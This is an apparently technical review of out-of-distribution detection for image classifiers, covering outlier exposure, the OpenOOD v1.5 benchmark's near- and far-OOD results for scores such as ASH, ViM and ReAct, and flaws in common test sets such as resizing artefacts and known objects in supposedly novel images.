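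Using outliers that resemble the known data has mixed effects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that making text outliers more like the known text greatly improved detection, apparently because the network could no longer rely on superficial cues. They also found that giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection on the hardest novel images but made it slightly worse on noise. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports an experiment with CIFAR-100 classifiers that used house numbers, CIFAR-10 or generated near-OOD images as outliers and kept Tiny ImageNet for an independent test. The paper interprets the results as support for training on near-OOD images.

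Outliers can also resemble the test data, which makes a benchmark result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tried to control this in OpenOOD v1.5. For the CIFAR classifiers, they started from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and dropped 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597, none of which is a class in the test data. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outlier classes used in training overlapped with the test classes. For the ImageNet-200 classifier, which distinguishes 200 ImageNet classes, they used the other 800 classes as outliers. The table gives AUROCs and the classifiers' accuracy on known images, all in percent.

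| Known data | Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 88.0 | 90.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 80.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | outlier exposure | 88.3 | 81.4 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | ordinary | 83.3 | 90.1 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | outlier exposure | 84.8 | 89.0 | 85.8 |

The eight-point near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 is large for this field. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the similarity between the 597 outlier classes and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Both are subsets of ImageNet, shrunk to the same size for a CIFAR network. Since the near-OOD figure is the average of the two test sets, a 16-point rise on Tiny ImageNet alone would account for the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, the other test set, the original experiments found a gain of 0.3 points with different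 outliers.

On ImageNet-200, the method raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.1, even though the outliers were real, varied and from the same source as the known images, which should suit the method well. Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the full ImageNet-1K, where they found it hard to collect outliers that don't overlap with the test data.

### Near saturation, then a reversal

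The best evidence for outlier exposure comes from Wang and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and Oxford, who compared training methods on tests from both OOD detection and open-set recognition. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, training with 300,000 random images as outliers raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability over six far-OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. The maximum logit and energy also reached 98.6%, so the choice of score no longer mattered much.

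The open-set tests are harder to dismiss because they include novel classes from the same dataset as the known ones. In the table, "4 + 10" means that the classifier was trained on four CIFAR-10 classes and then tested with ten novel classes from CIFAR-100. All AUROCs are percentages, with maximum softmax probability as the score.

| Open-set test | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
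| CIFAR-10, six known and four novel classes | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR, 4 + 10 | 93.8 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR, 4 + 50 | 90.2 | 98.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, split by class | 79.8 | 78.7 |

In the first row, outlier exposure removed more than half of the remaining error on near novel classes, and a change of camera or source can't explain the result. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the AUROC fell slightly.

Wang and colleagues also recorded the largest activation in each of four successive blocks of layers to see where in the network the difference arises. After ordinary training, some far-OOD datasets, such as house numbers, differ from known images in the early blocks but look more like them in the later ones. After outlier exposure, the early blocks respond much the same to known and novel images, and the later blocks separate them. This fits the idea that the extra term makes the network keep information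 that classification alone would let it discard.

They then moved to larger images and a ResNet-50, with novel classes sorted into easy and hard by their similarity to the known ones. The outliers came from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs. The next table gives AUROCs, in percent, for the maximum logit.

| Known and novel classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
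|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds, easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| Birds, hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars, hard | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

Outlier exposure made detection worse, except for small gains on ImageNet with Places. On aircraft with YFCC15M, detection dropped by 16 points. Using more varied outliers did not help, since YFCC15M, a broad Flickr collection, did worse than Places, a set of scene photographs, in every row.

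Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the distance between the outliers and the test images. For each novel image, they measured the average distance from its feature vector to its K nearest neighbours among the outliers, then averaged over the dataset. Detection was worse where this distance was larger, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern. The nearest neighbours of a novel image were usually outliers on the small benchmarks, but often were not on the large ones.

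This is a correlation over a few datasets, and the nearest-neighbour search used networks trained with outlier exposure. If such a network has learned to group novel images with outliers, their closeness may be partly a result of success as well as a cause of it.

Distance also can't fully explain the results, because Hendrycks and colleagues improved a house-number classifier with outliers that look nothing like the ones it was tested on. After training with natural photographs as outliers, it detected icons and emojis with an AUROC of 99.8%, up from 96.4%. A feature such as "looks like a digit" separates the house numbers from both the photographs and the emojis. For a classifier of bird species, the corresponding feature is "looks like a bird", which an unfamiliar species also has. The training outliers need to require the same distinctions as the novel classes will, and random photographs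 seldom require telling one bird species from another. It is less clear why detection should become worse than it is without outliers. The network may come to rely more on features that all birds share.

*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also starts from the problem that auxiliary outliers can differ arbitrarily from the ones met in use. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the method trains on the worst outliers within a limited distance of the auxiliary set. This widens the region the outliers cover, but someone still has to choose the set and the distance.

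### What it costs the classifier

Outlier exposure reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on images of known classes from the usual source. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning with outliers raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. In OpenOOD v1.5, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

Li and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy on images of known classes that look different from the training data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the 597 outlier classes, using OpenOOD's code and three random seeds. They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, and on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other datasets that share CIFAR-10's classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these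 datasets.

When the logits are nearly equal, a small disturbance can change which one is largest, even though a uniform target does not by itself favour a wrong class. The choice of outliers may have made matters worse, because STL-10, CINIC-10 and the outlier set all contain ImageNet photographs. The network could have learned to treat the look of a shrunken ImageNet picture as a sign of novelty. This problem does not affect the corrupted CIFAR images.

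In the same experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the novel datasets but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, even though a person would find digits the easiest images to tell from cats and trucks. Li and colleagues suggest that digits differ too much from natural photographs for what the classifier learned from the outliers to apply.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and classification together. They counted an image as handled correctly if the system accepted it and classified it correctly, or rejected it when the classifier would have been wrong. With maximum softmax probability as the score, the share of images handled correctly, averaged over thresholds, was 66.1% after ordinary training and 62.3% after outlier exposure with YFCC15M.

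### An explicit "other" class

With outlier exposure, the classifier can still choose only among known classes, which Li and colleagues regard as the method's basic flaw. The obvious alternative is to add an "other" class and train the classifier to assign the outliers to it.

Li and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-100 classes. Keyboard and porcupine were the known classes, and images of cups and skyscrapers made up the "other" class. The remaining CIFAR-100 classes served as novel data. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They measured resemblance by comparing the class names in a language model, which is only a rough guide to how the images look. For example, "mouse" may score as close to "keyboard" because it can also mean a computer mouse.

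Two outlier classes are very few, and Hendrycks and colleagues' results suggest that thirty would have done better. The experiment is most useful as a small, visible case of what the density formula implies. At a feature vector shared by porcupines of density a and outliers of density b, the ideal probability of "other" is

p_other = λb / (a + λb)

This depends on the same ratio, λb/a, as the ideal confidence under outlier exposure, so the two methods would rank points in the same order where only one known class occurs. A hamster is near the porcupines, where there are no cups or skyscrapers, so b is close to zero and both methods would accept it.

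Hendrycks and colleagues tried the extra class with their large outlier sets and found it less competitive than a uniform target, even though it can distinguish "cat or dog" from "neither" and a uniform output cannot. The difference in performance presumably arises on images unlike anything in training. The network assigns such an image to the extra class only if the image activates features associated with the outliers, whereas with a uniform target it may be enough that the image doesn't activate the features of any known class.

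## The OpenOOD comparison of near and far novel classes

The results so far come mostly from the papers that introduced each detector, and each paper used its own datasets, networks and tuning images. OpenOOD runs the detectors under one set of rules and reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.

### Why a common benchmark

Yang and colleagues built the first version of OpenOOD in 2022, partly because some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Papers that used the same datasets sometimes prepared the images differently, and some tests were so easy that AUROC exceeded 99%, which left little room to distinguish between methods.

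For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 recent papers and found that those using the same known dataset did not consistently test on the same novel ones. They also object that OOD detection and open-set recognition have separate tests, so methods from the two fields are seldom compared. Finally, they criticize papers, including the ODIN paper, that chose settings using images from the datasets they tested on.

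### Datasets and rules

OpenOOD v1.5 has four main benchmarks, one for each set of known classes.

| Known data | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Outlier tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | part of OpenImage-O |
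| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | part of OpenImage-O |

The main rule is that no novel class in the test images may appear in the outliers used for tuning or in those that methods such as outlier exposure train on. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the known classes, then set aside 1,000 more Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 classes, for tuning. They also set aside known-class images for tuning, using 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If a score has settings, the code tries several values and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the tuning images.

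For the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used a single pretrained ResNet-50, so those results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The AUROC for a group is the unweighted average over its datasets, so NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images, counts as much as SSB-hard, with 49,000.

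### Four later scores

Four of the prominent post-hoc scores in the comparison are newer than energy. Nearest neighbours measures the distance from an input's feature vector to the closest feature vectors of training images, so unlike Mahalanobis distance it assumes no particular cluster shape. ViM finds the main directions along which the training features vary, measures the length of the part of the input's feature vector outside them, and combines that length with the logits. ReAct caps large activations in the feature vector before computing the logits. With a cap of 3, the features (1, 2, 9) become (1, 2, 3), which keeps one extreme feature from producing a high logit. ASH removes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. ReAct and ASH then compute an energy-style score.

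ReAct takes barely longer to compute than maximum softmax probability, but Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and nearest neighbours can be orders of magnitude slower. Nearest neighbours also has to store the training features.

### The results

The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues in percent, with the near-OOD figure first and the far-OOD figure second.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
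|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
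| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats maximum softmax probability by 10.5 points on far-OOD data (95.7% against 85.2%) but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD data (78.2% against 76.0%). If error is the distance from 100%, ASH removes 71% of it on far-OOD data and 9% on near-OOD data. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, ASH raises far-OOD detection from good to excellent, while near-OOD detection stays fair.

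Several other scores do better than maximum softmax probability on far classes but worse on near ones. ViM is 7.5 points better on far-OOD data and 3.9 points worse on near-OOD data, and nearest neighbours is 5 points better on far-OOD data and 5 points worse on near-OOD data. Of the 18 post-hoc alternatives to maximum softmax probability in the full ImageNet-1K results, 14 beat it on far-OOD data, but only six do on near-OOD data. Temperature scaling, which just divides the logits by a constant to calibrate the probabilities, ranks third among those six (77.1%), behind ASH and ReAct.

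Plain Mahalanobis distance does worst in the ImageNet-1K column, and its near-OOD AUROC of 55.4% is close to chance. The relative version recovers all of that loss, but ends only one point above maximum softmax probability. (The fault is not in the formula alone, since the plain distance reaches 79.0% on the same near-OOD data with a vision transformer.)

FPR95 shows the contrast more starkly. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, reran the ImageNet-1K benchmark with the same ResNet-50. Replacing maximum softmax probability with ASH lowered FPR95 from 51.5% to 19.5% on far-OOD data, but only from 65.7% to 63.3% on near-OOD data. (If they kept OpenOOD v1.5's definition, this is the share of known images wrongly flagged.)

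Zhang and colleagues found that near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K tends to rise with far-OOD AUROC, but more slowly. They suggest that this is because near-OOD detection is harder and because researchers have mainly used far-OOD data to design and test their methods. The benchmark's tuning data may add to the effect. For ImageNet, the tuning outliers come from OpenImage-O, which is one of the far-OOD test sets, so tuning favours settings that suit far-OOD images. Tuning cannot be the main cause, because the energy score, with its temperature fixed at 1, has nothing to tune and shows the same pattern, gaining 4.2 points on far-OOD data and losing 0.1 on near-OOD data.

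A new score may still help when used alongside maximum softmax probability instead of replacing it. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* with a system that accepts an image only if two scores both pass their thresholds. An acceptance counts as correct if the image belongs to a known class and the classifier labels it correctly. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at the best pair of thresholds.

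For a CIFAR-100 classifier, maximum softmax probability alone had an F1 of 67.4% when the test set included near-OOD images and 57.0% when it included far-OOD images. Adding the best of more than a dozen second scores raised F1 by only 0.3 points, to 67.7%, with near-OOD images and by 2.2 points, to 59.2%, with far-OOD images. The thresholds were chosen in hindsight, and the second could always be set low enough to accept every image, so adding a score could not lower F1. With an ImageNet transformer, both gains were below one point.

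### The order changes with the known data

ASH is the best score in the table on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, where its near-OOD AUROC is 75.3%, nearly 13 points below maximum softmax probability. It also trails by 12 points on far-OOD data. Nearest neighbours has the highest near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc score on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, but on ImageNet-1K it beats only the plain Mahalanobis distance among the scores in the table.

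On CIFAR-100, hardly any method improves on maximum softmax probability for near classes. The best post-hoc score, the maximum logit, reaches 81.1%, compared with 80.3% for softmax. ViM is slightly better than softmax on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data but five points worse on CIFAR-100's.

Methods that change the training show the same reversal. RotPred, which also trains the classifier to predict how far an image has been rotated, had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 92.7%, among the methods in the main comparison that use no outliers. On CIFAR-100, it beat maximum softmax probability by 10.6 points on far-OOD data but trailed it by 3.8 points on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD lead was half a point.

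Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no single winner. Temperature scaling comes closest to a safe choice because it is the only post-hoc score in their main results that beats maximum softmax probability on both near-OOD and far-OOD data in all four benchmarks. But its lead on near-OOD data is at most 1.1 points, and on CIFAR-10 that lead is less than 0.1 points, which is well within the variation between training runs.

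### How the datasets became near or far

For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel datasets by content, with objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. They judged this impractical for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles one of them. Instead, they ran the detectors and labeled datasets "near" if the AUROCs were low and "far" if they were high.

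The near-OOD figures on ImageNet are therefore lower partly by definition. Zhang and colleagues cite the large margin between the groups as a sign that they differ in difficulty, but sorting datasets by difficulty guarantees a margin. The sorting also tends to produce the contrast in gains between them. If ASH or ReAct had greatly improved detection on a difficult dataset, that dataset would have looked easier and might have ended up in the far group.

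The first version of OpenOOD shows how much the results depend on which datasets are grouped as near and which as far. Yang and colleagues called a dataset near if it differed from the known data only in its classes, and far if it also looked clearly different. For ImageNet, their near-OOD group contained iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a dataset of species, and their far-OOD group contained textures, MNIST and SVHN. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group. The next table gives each score's lead over maximum softmax probability in AUROC points, with a ResNet-50 in both versions.

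| Score | Near, 2022 grouping | Far, 2022 grouping | Near, v1.5 | Far, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +10.0 | +9.0 | +1.4 | +8.4 |
| ViM | +10.6 | +12.2 | −3.9 | +7.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | +11.5 | +11.8 | −4.9 | +5.0 |

Under the first grouping, these scores improved near-OOD detection about as much as far-OOD detection. The comparison somewhat overstates their gains, because ImageNet-O contains only images that fooled a ResNet-50's softmax, which lowers the baseline. Still, a reader in 2022 would have concluded that better scores were improving the detection of near classes on ImageNet. The next version supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

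The difference in difficulty between the near and far groups also depends on the classifier and the score. With one of the ImageNet classifiers that Lee and Kang tested, ViM had an AUROC of 90.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, and 89.4% on Textures, a far-OOD one, but only 76.5% on SSB-hard. *RankOOD* (2025), which uses 200 ImageNet classes as known data, reports a similar pattern for maximum softmax probability, with an FPR95 of 43.7% on NINCO, 44.6% on Textures and 66.0% on SSB-hard. In both cases NINCO is about as hard as Textures, and the near-OOD average is poor mainly because of SSB-hard.

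Other papers divide near-OOD from far-OOD differently. *MM++* (2026) lists NINCO as far-OOD, and its near-OOD group includes corrupted and restyled pictures of ImageNet's own classes, which OpenOOD counts as known. Its near-OOD figures therefore measure something different from OpenOOD's.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark gives better evidence because its datasets were sorted into near and far groups without using the detectors' results. Maximum softmax probability has a higher AUROC on near-OOD data (80.3%) than on far-OOD data (77.8%), and ODIN, energy and ReAct also do slightly better on the near group. But the largest gain of any post-hoc score over softmax is still greater on far-OOD data (5.2 points, by relative Mahalanobis distance) than on near-OOD data (0.8 points, by the maximum logit).

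So sorting by difficulty can't explain the whole contrast. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear, since nearest neighbours gains 2.6 points on near-OOD data and 2.2 on far-OOD data. The CIFAR-100 figures don't rule out an effect of resemblance, because the near and far groups differ in many ways besides how close their classes are to the known ones. Vaze and colleagues tested closeness more cleanly by sorting bird species within one collection by shared attributes, and they found the similar species nine points harder.

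### Near-OOD results from 2025 and 2026

The next table compares two strong recent results with the best figures that Zhang and colleagues obtained without outlier training data. The results are near-OOD AUROCs in percent, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. The last column gives the share of the gap between maximum softmax probability's AUROC and 100% that the recent result closes. Other papers may report higher figures.

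| Known data | Softmax | Best in OpenOOD v1.5 | Recent result | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 92.7 (RotPred) | 92.4 (BootOOD) | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 81.1 (maximum logit) | 83.1 (BootOOD) | 14% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.1 (RegMixup, softmax) | 84.2 (BootOOD) | 5% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 82.2 (AugMix, ASH) | 81.3 (ASH, added signal) | 22% |

AugMix is a data augmentation method designed to make classifiers robust by training them on altered images. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, a larger gain than ASH itself had brought, while far-OOD AUROC rose by only 0.3 points. They suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on incidental cues, such as fine high-frequency patterns, which novel images can also contain.

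*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also changes the training. It first trains a classifier until the feature vectors of each class gather tightly around the class mean. It then blends the feature vectors of two images from different classes and trains the network to place such blends closer to the centre of all the features. The blends stand in for near novel classes, on the assumption that these fall between the known ones. This would hold for a pickup truck that lies between "automobile" and "truck", but not for one that lies among the trucks.

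The results depend on using a different score for each dataset. The reported figures come from the length of the feature vector on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the class probabilities on CIFAR-100, and maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-200. CIFAR-100 needed a different score from CIFAR-10 because feature-vector length has an AUROC of 43.1% there, which is worse than chance. Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose the score using known validation images, but known images alone can't show which score best separates novel ones. With maximum softmax probability on all three datasets, AUROC would be 89.2%, 82.3% and 84.2%, one to two points above an ordinarily trained classifier.

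Shin and Kim leave the classifier unchanged and look for information that existing scores miss. In their account, a far-OOD input fails to activate many of the features typical of its predicted class, which general scores detect, but a near-OOD input activates them much as a known image does. Only the exact combination of activations differs. They therefore use three steps to measure how unusual that combination is for the predicted class.

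1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's feature vectors. This is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each feature vector from just a few of them.
2. For each class, pick the 16 directions that are most active on its training images, and compute the mean and covariance of the class within the space they span.
3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance z to the mean of the predicted class, within that space only.

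They then combine z with any existing score s. The new score is

S(x) = s̃(x) − 0.5 · z̃(x)

where the tildes mean that both quantities are standardised by their mean and standard deviation on correctly classified known images. The weight of 0.5 is the same for every classifier and every score, and nothing is tuned on novel images.

Using 16 directions also leaves enough data to estimate a separate covariance for each class, since a covariance matrix for 16 features has only 136 distinct entries. The near-OOD gain over Mahalanobis++ depended on both the choice of directions and the separate covariances. The gain vanished with 16 random directions, and with one covariance for all classes it nearly vanished on the ResNet-50.

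Adding the distance raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 existing scores and seven ImageNet classifiers. On the ResNet-50, the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 76.0% to 79.3%, above the 78.2% that ASH reached without the distance. ASH itself rose to 81.3%. Its far-OOD AUROC barely changed, from 95.7% to 95.6%, so the gap between its far-OOD and near-OOD AUROC shrank from 17.6 points to 14.3. The improvement is still modest, and ASH's near-OOD FPR95 fell only from 63.3% to 61.3%.

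A new detector can improve on earlier scores for far classes but not for near ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that scores an input by how much the classifier's output changes when its weights are varied. On far-OOD data, one version beat the post-hoc scores it was compared with, reaching AUROCs of 93.9% for CIFAR-10 and 86.2% for CIFAR-100. Its near-OOD AUROCs were 85.2% and 76.9%, about three points below those of maximum softmax probability in Zhang and colleagues' results.

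A different classifier can bring larger gains than any of these scores. With the Lee and Kang classifier mentioned above, maximum softmax probability averages 80.6% over SSB-hard and NINCO. GEN, a score related to the entropy of the probabilities, averages 84.7%, compared with 76.9% on the ResNet-50. Shin and Kim report a near-OOD AUROC of 85.0% with another of their classifiers, which would remove 37% of the ResNet-50 baseline's error. Pre-training can also help. Zhang and colleagues found that features from DINOv2, a model trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, clearly beat those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. CLIP's features were clearly better only on far-OOD data.

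How far pre-training has closed the gap depends on which near novel images are used. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) selected such images from ImageNet's own validation set. They reviewed images that an earlier re-labelling effort could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that show an identifiable object from another class. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the images of known classes, so a detector can't rely on a difference in source to tell them apart.

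They tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight classifiers, several of them pre-trained on far more data than ImageNet-1K. Even the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a relative version of Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3, a seven-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2. The lowest FPR95 on the ResNet-50 was 80.2%. With EVA02-L, another large pre-trained model, the lowest FPR95 was 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO. There are only 655 images, and they are an extreme case, since each one had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. But the results suggest that the strongest classifiers have improved much more on NINCO than on the hardest near novel classes.

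## Test sets that confuse new classes with other differences

The 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs differ from images of the known classes in little besides their class, which is true of few test sets. On many test sets, a detector can do well by picking up on differences in how the images were resized, collected or styled. Others include images that really do contain a known object, and a detector loses points for recognising it.

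### Artefacts from resizing

The ODIN paper shrank Tiny ImageNet images and LSUN scenes to 32×32 pixels, and many later papers used the same files as novel data for CIFAR classifiers. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that a faulty resizing operation had left noise in both sets. To measure how much the noise gives away, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

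TV(x) = sum over neighbouring pixels i and j of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

and treats an image as novel if this total is far from the average for the training images, in either direction. The table gives its AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

| Novel images | AUROC of the pixel score |
|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5 |
| LSUN, corrected resizing | 44.1 |
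| ImageNet, corrected resizing | 52.8 |
| SVHN | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 |

On the two faulty sets, the pixel score did better than the maximum softmax probability of a trained ResNet-18, which had AUROCs of 90.7% and 88.3%. Once Tack and colleagues had made new versions with a correct resizing operation, the pixel score was no better than guessing. (The corrected ImageNet images also come from a different selection of classes, so that comparison is less clean than the one for LSUN.)

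The artefacts helped some detectors more than others. On LSUN, correcting the images lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 90.7% to 87.5%, and that of a detector based on predicting image rotation from 89.2% to 77.7%. A ranking on the faulty images could therefore favour the method that responds most to noise. ODIN's large gains on resized Tiny ImageNet are hard to interpret for the same reason.

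Zhang and colleagues left both sets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the artefacts make detection trivial. They also note that PyTorch-OOD, another library for comparing detectors, still included them in May 2023. Removing faulty files doesn't remove every shortcut, as the SVHN row shows. House-number images differ from CIFAR-10 photographs at the pixel level even when prepared correctly.

One remedy is to take the novel images from the same source as the known ones. Each near-OOD group in OpenOOD v1.5 contains such a dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share a parent collection, and SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. But a shared source makes it more likely that the "novel" images show known objects.

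### Known objects in novel photographs

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) count an image as novel for an ImageNet-1K classifier only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, not even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and set aside the unclear cases. The table gives the share of the remaining images that contained a known object.

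| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay", while SSB-hard has "rainbow lorikeet" and ImageNet has "lorikeet". In other cases, the labels don't seem to overlap, but the images show known classes. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, and images labeled with the texture "striped" often show zebras.

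Test images that contain both a novel class and a known one penalise good classifiers in particular. In one photograph, a flying fox (novel) hangs near some oranges (known). A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, so it got credit for detecting a novel image.

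Contamination also limits the score a detector can reach. Suppose a detector recognises every known object in SSB-hard and scores those images like ordinary known ones. At the 95% threshold, it accepts 95% of the contaminated 41.6%, so its FPR95 is about 40% even if it rejects every truly novel image. Its AUROC is 58.4% plus half of 41.6%, or about 79%. Real detectors can exceed this figure because small or half-hidden objects may score lower than typical known images. Still, MahaVar's 73.0% on SSB-hard looks less poor when compared with 79% than with 100%. Every near-OOD average for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 includes this dataset.

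Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their samples and tested the same vision transformer again. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and the difference between them look smaller.

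The NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) dataset has 64 classes, more than half of which come from the Species dataset. Its creators looked at every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses displayed beside it to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and discarded any image they were unsure about.

Rankings on NINCO differ from those on the older datasets. For one pre-trained vision transformer, ViM was the best score on the older sets, but Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO, and relative Mahalanobis distance moved from sixth to second. Among classifiers scored by maximum softmax probability, transformers pre-trained with CLIP led on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, did better on NINCO. NINCO has different classes from the older sets and also removes their contamination, so cleaning alone may not explain the new rankings. However, Bitterwolf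 and colleagues report that results on the cleaned samples of the older sets lead to similar overall conclusions.

Even with clean images, detectors miss many examples of new classes. With Mahalanobis distance, the same transformer had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, compared with 51.9% with maximum softmax probability. But the results varied widely between classes. The Mahalanobis detector accepted as known 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it took for bagels. A network can learn to tell such classes apart, since a transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of the fur seals correctly.

 

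Instead of deleting doubtful images, *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) handles overlap by sorting ImageNet classes into known, near-OOD and far-OOD, according to how close their meaning is to the classes of a Places365 scene classifier. That classifier labels a photograph from the ImageNet class "alp" as a mountain and one from "mountain tent" as a campsite. A user would accept both labels even though the class names differ, so a detector shouldn't have to reject the photographs. Someone still has to decide how close in meaning a class must be to belong in each group. Recalcati and colleagues compared manual and automatic ways of sorting the classes and found that the measured performance of detectors depends on the choice.

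### Isolating the new class

NINCO's images contain no known objects, but most come from outside ImageNet, so a detector could still respond to their source rather than their class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD to avoid both known objects and differences in source. They started from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as the known ones, and removed classes in several steps.

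1. They removed the 1,000 known classes, along with every broader or narrower class in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert" goes because it can include ice cream, a known class.
2. They removed everything under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but is not listed as a broader class.
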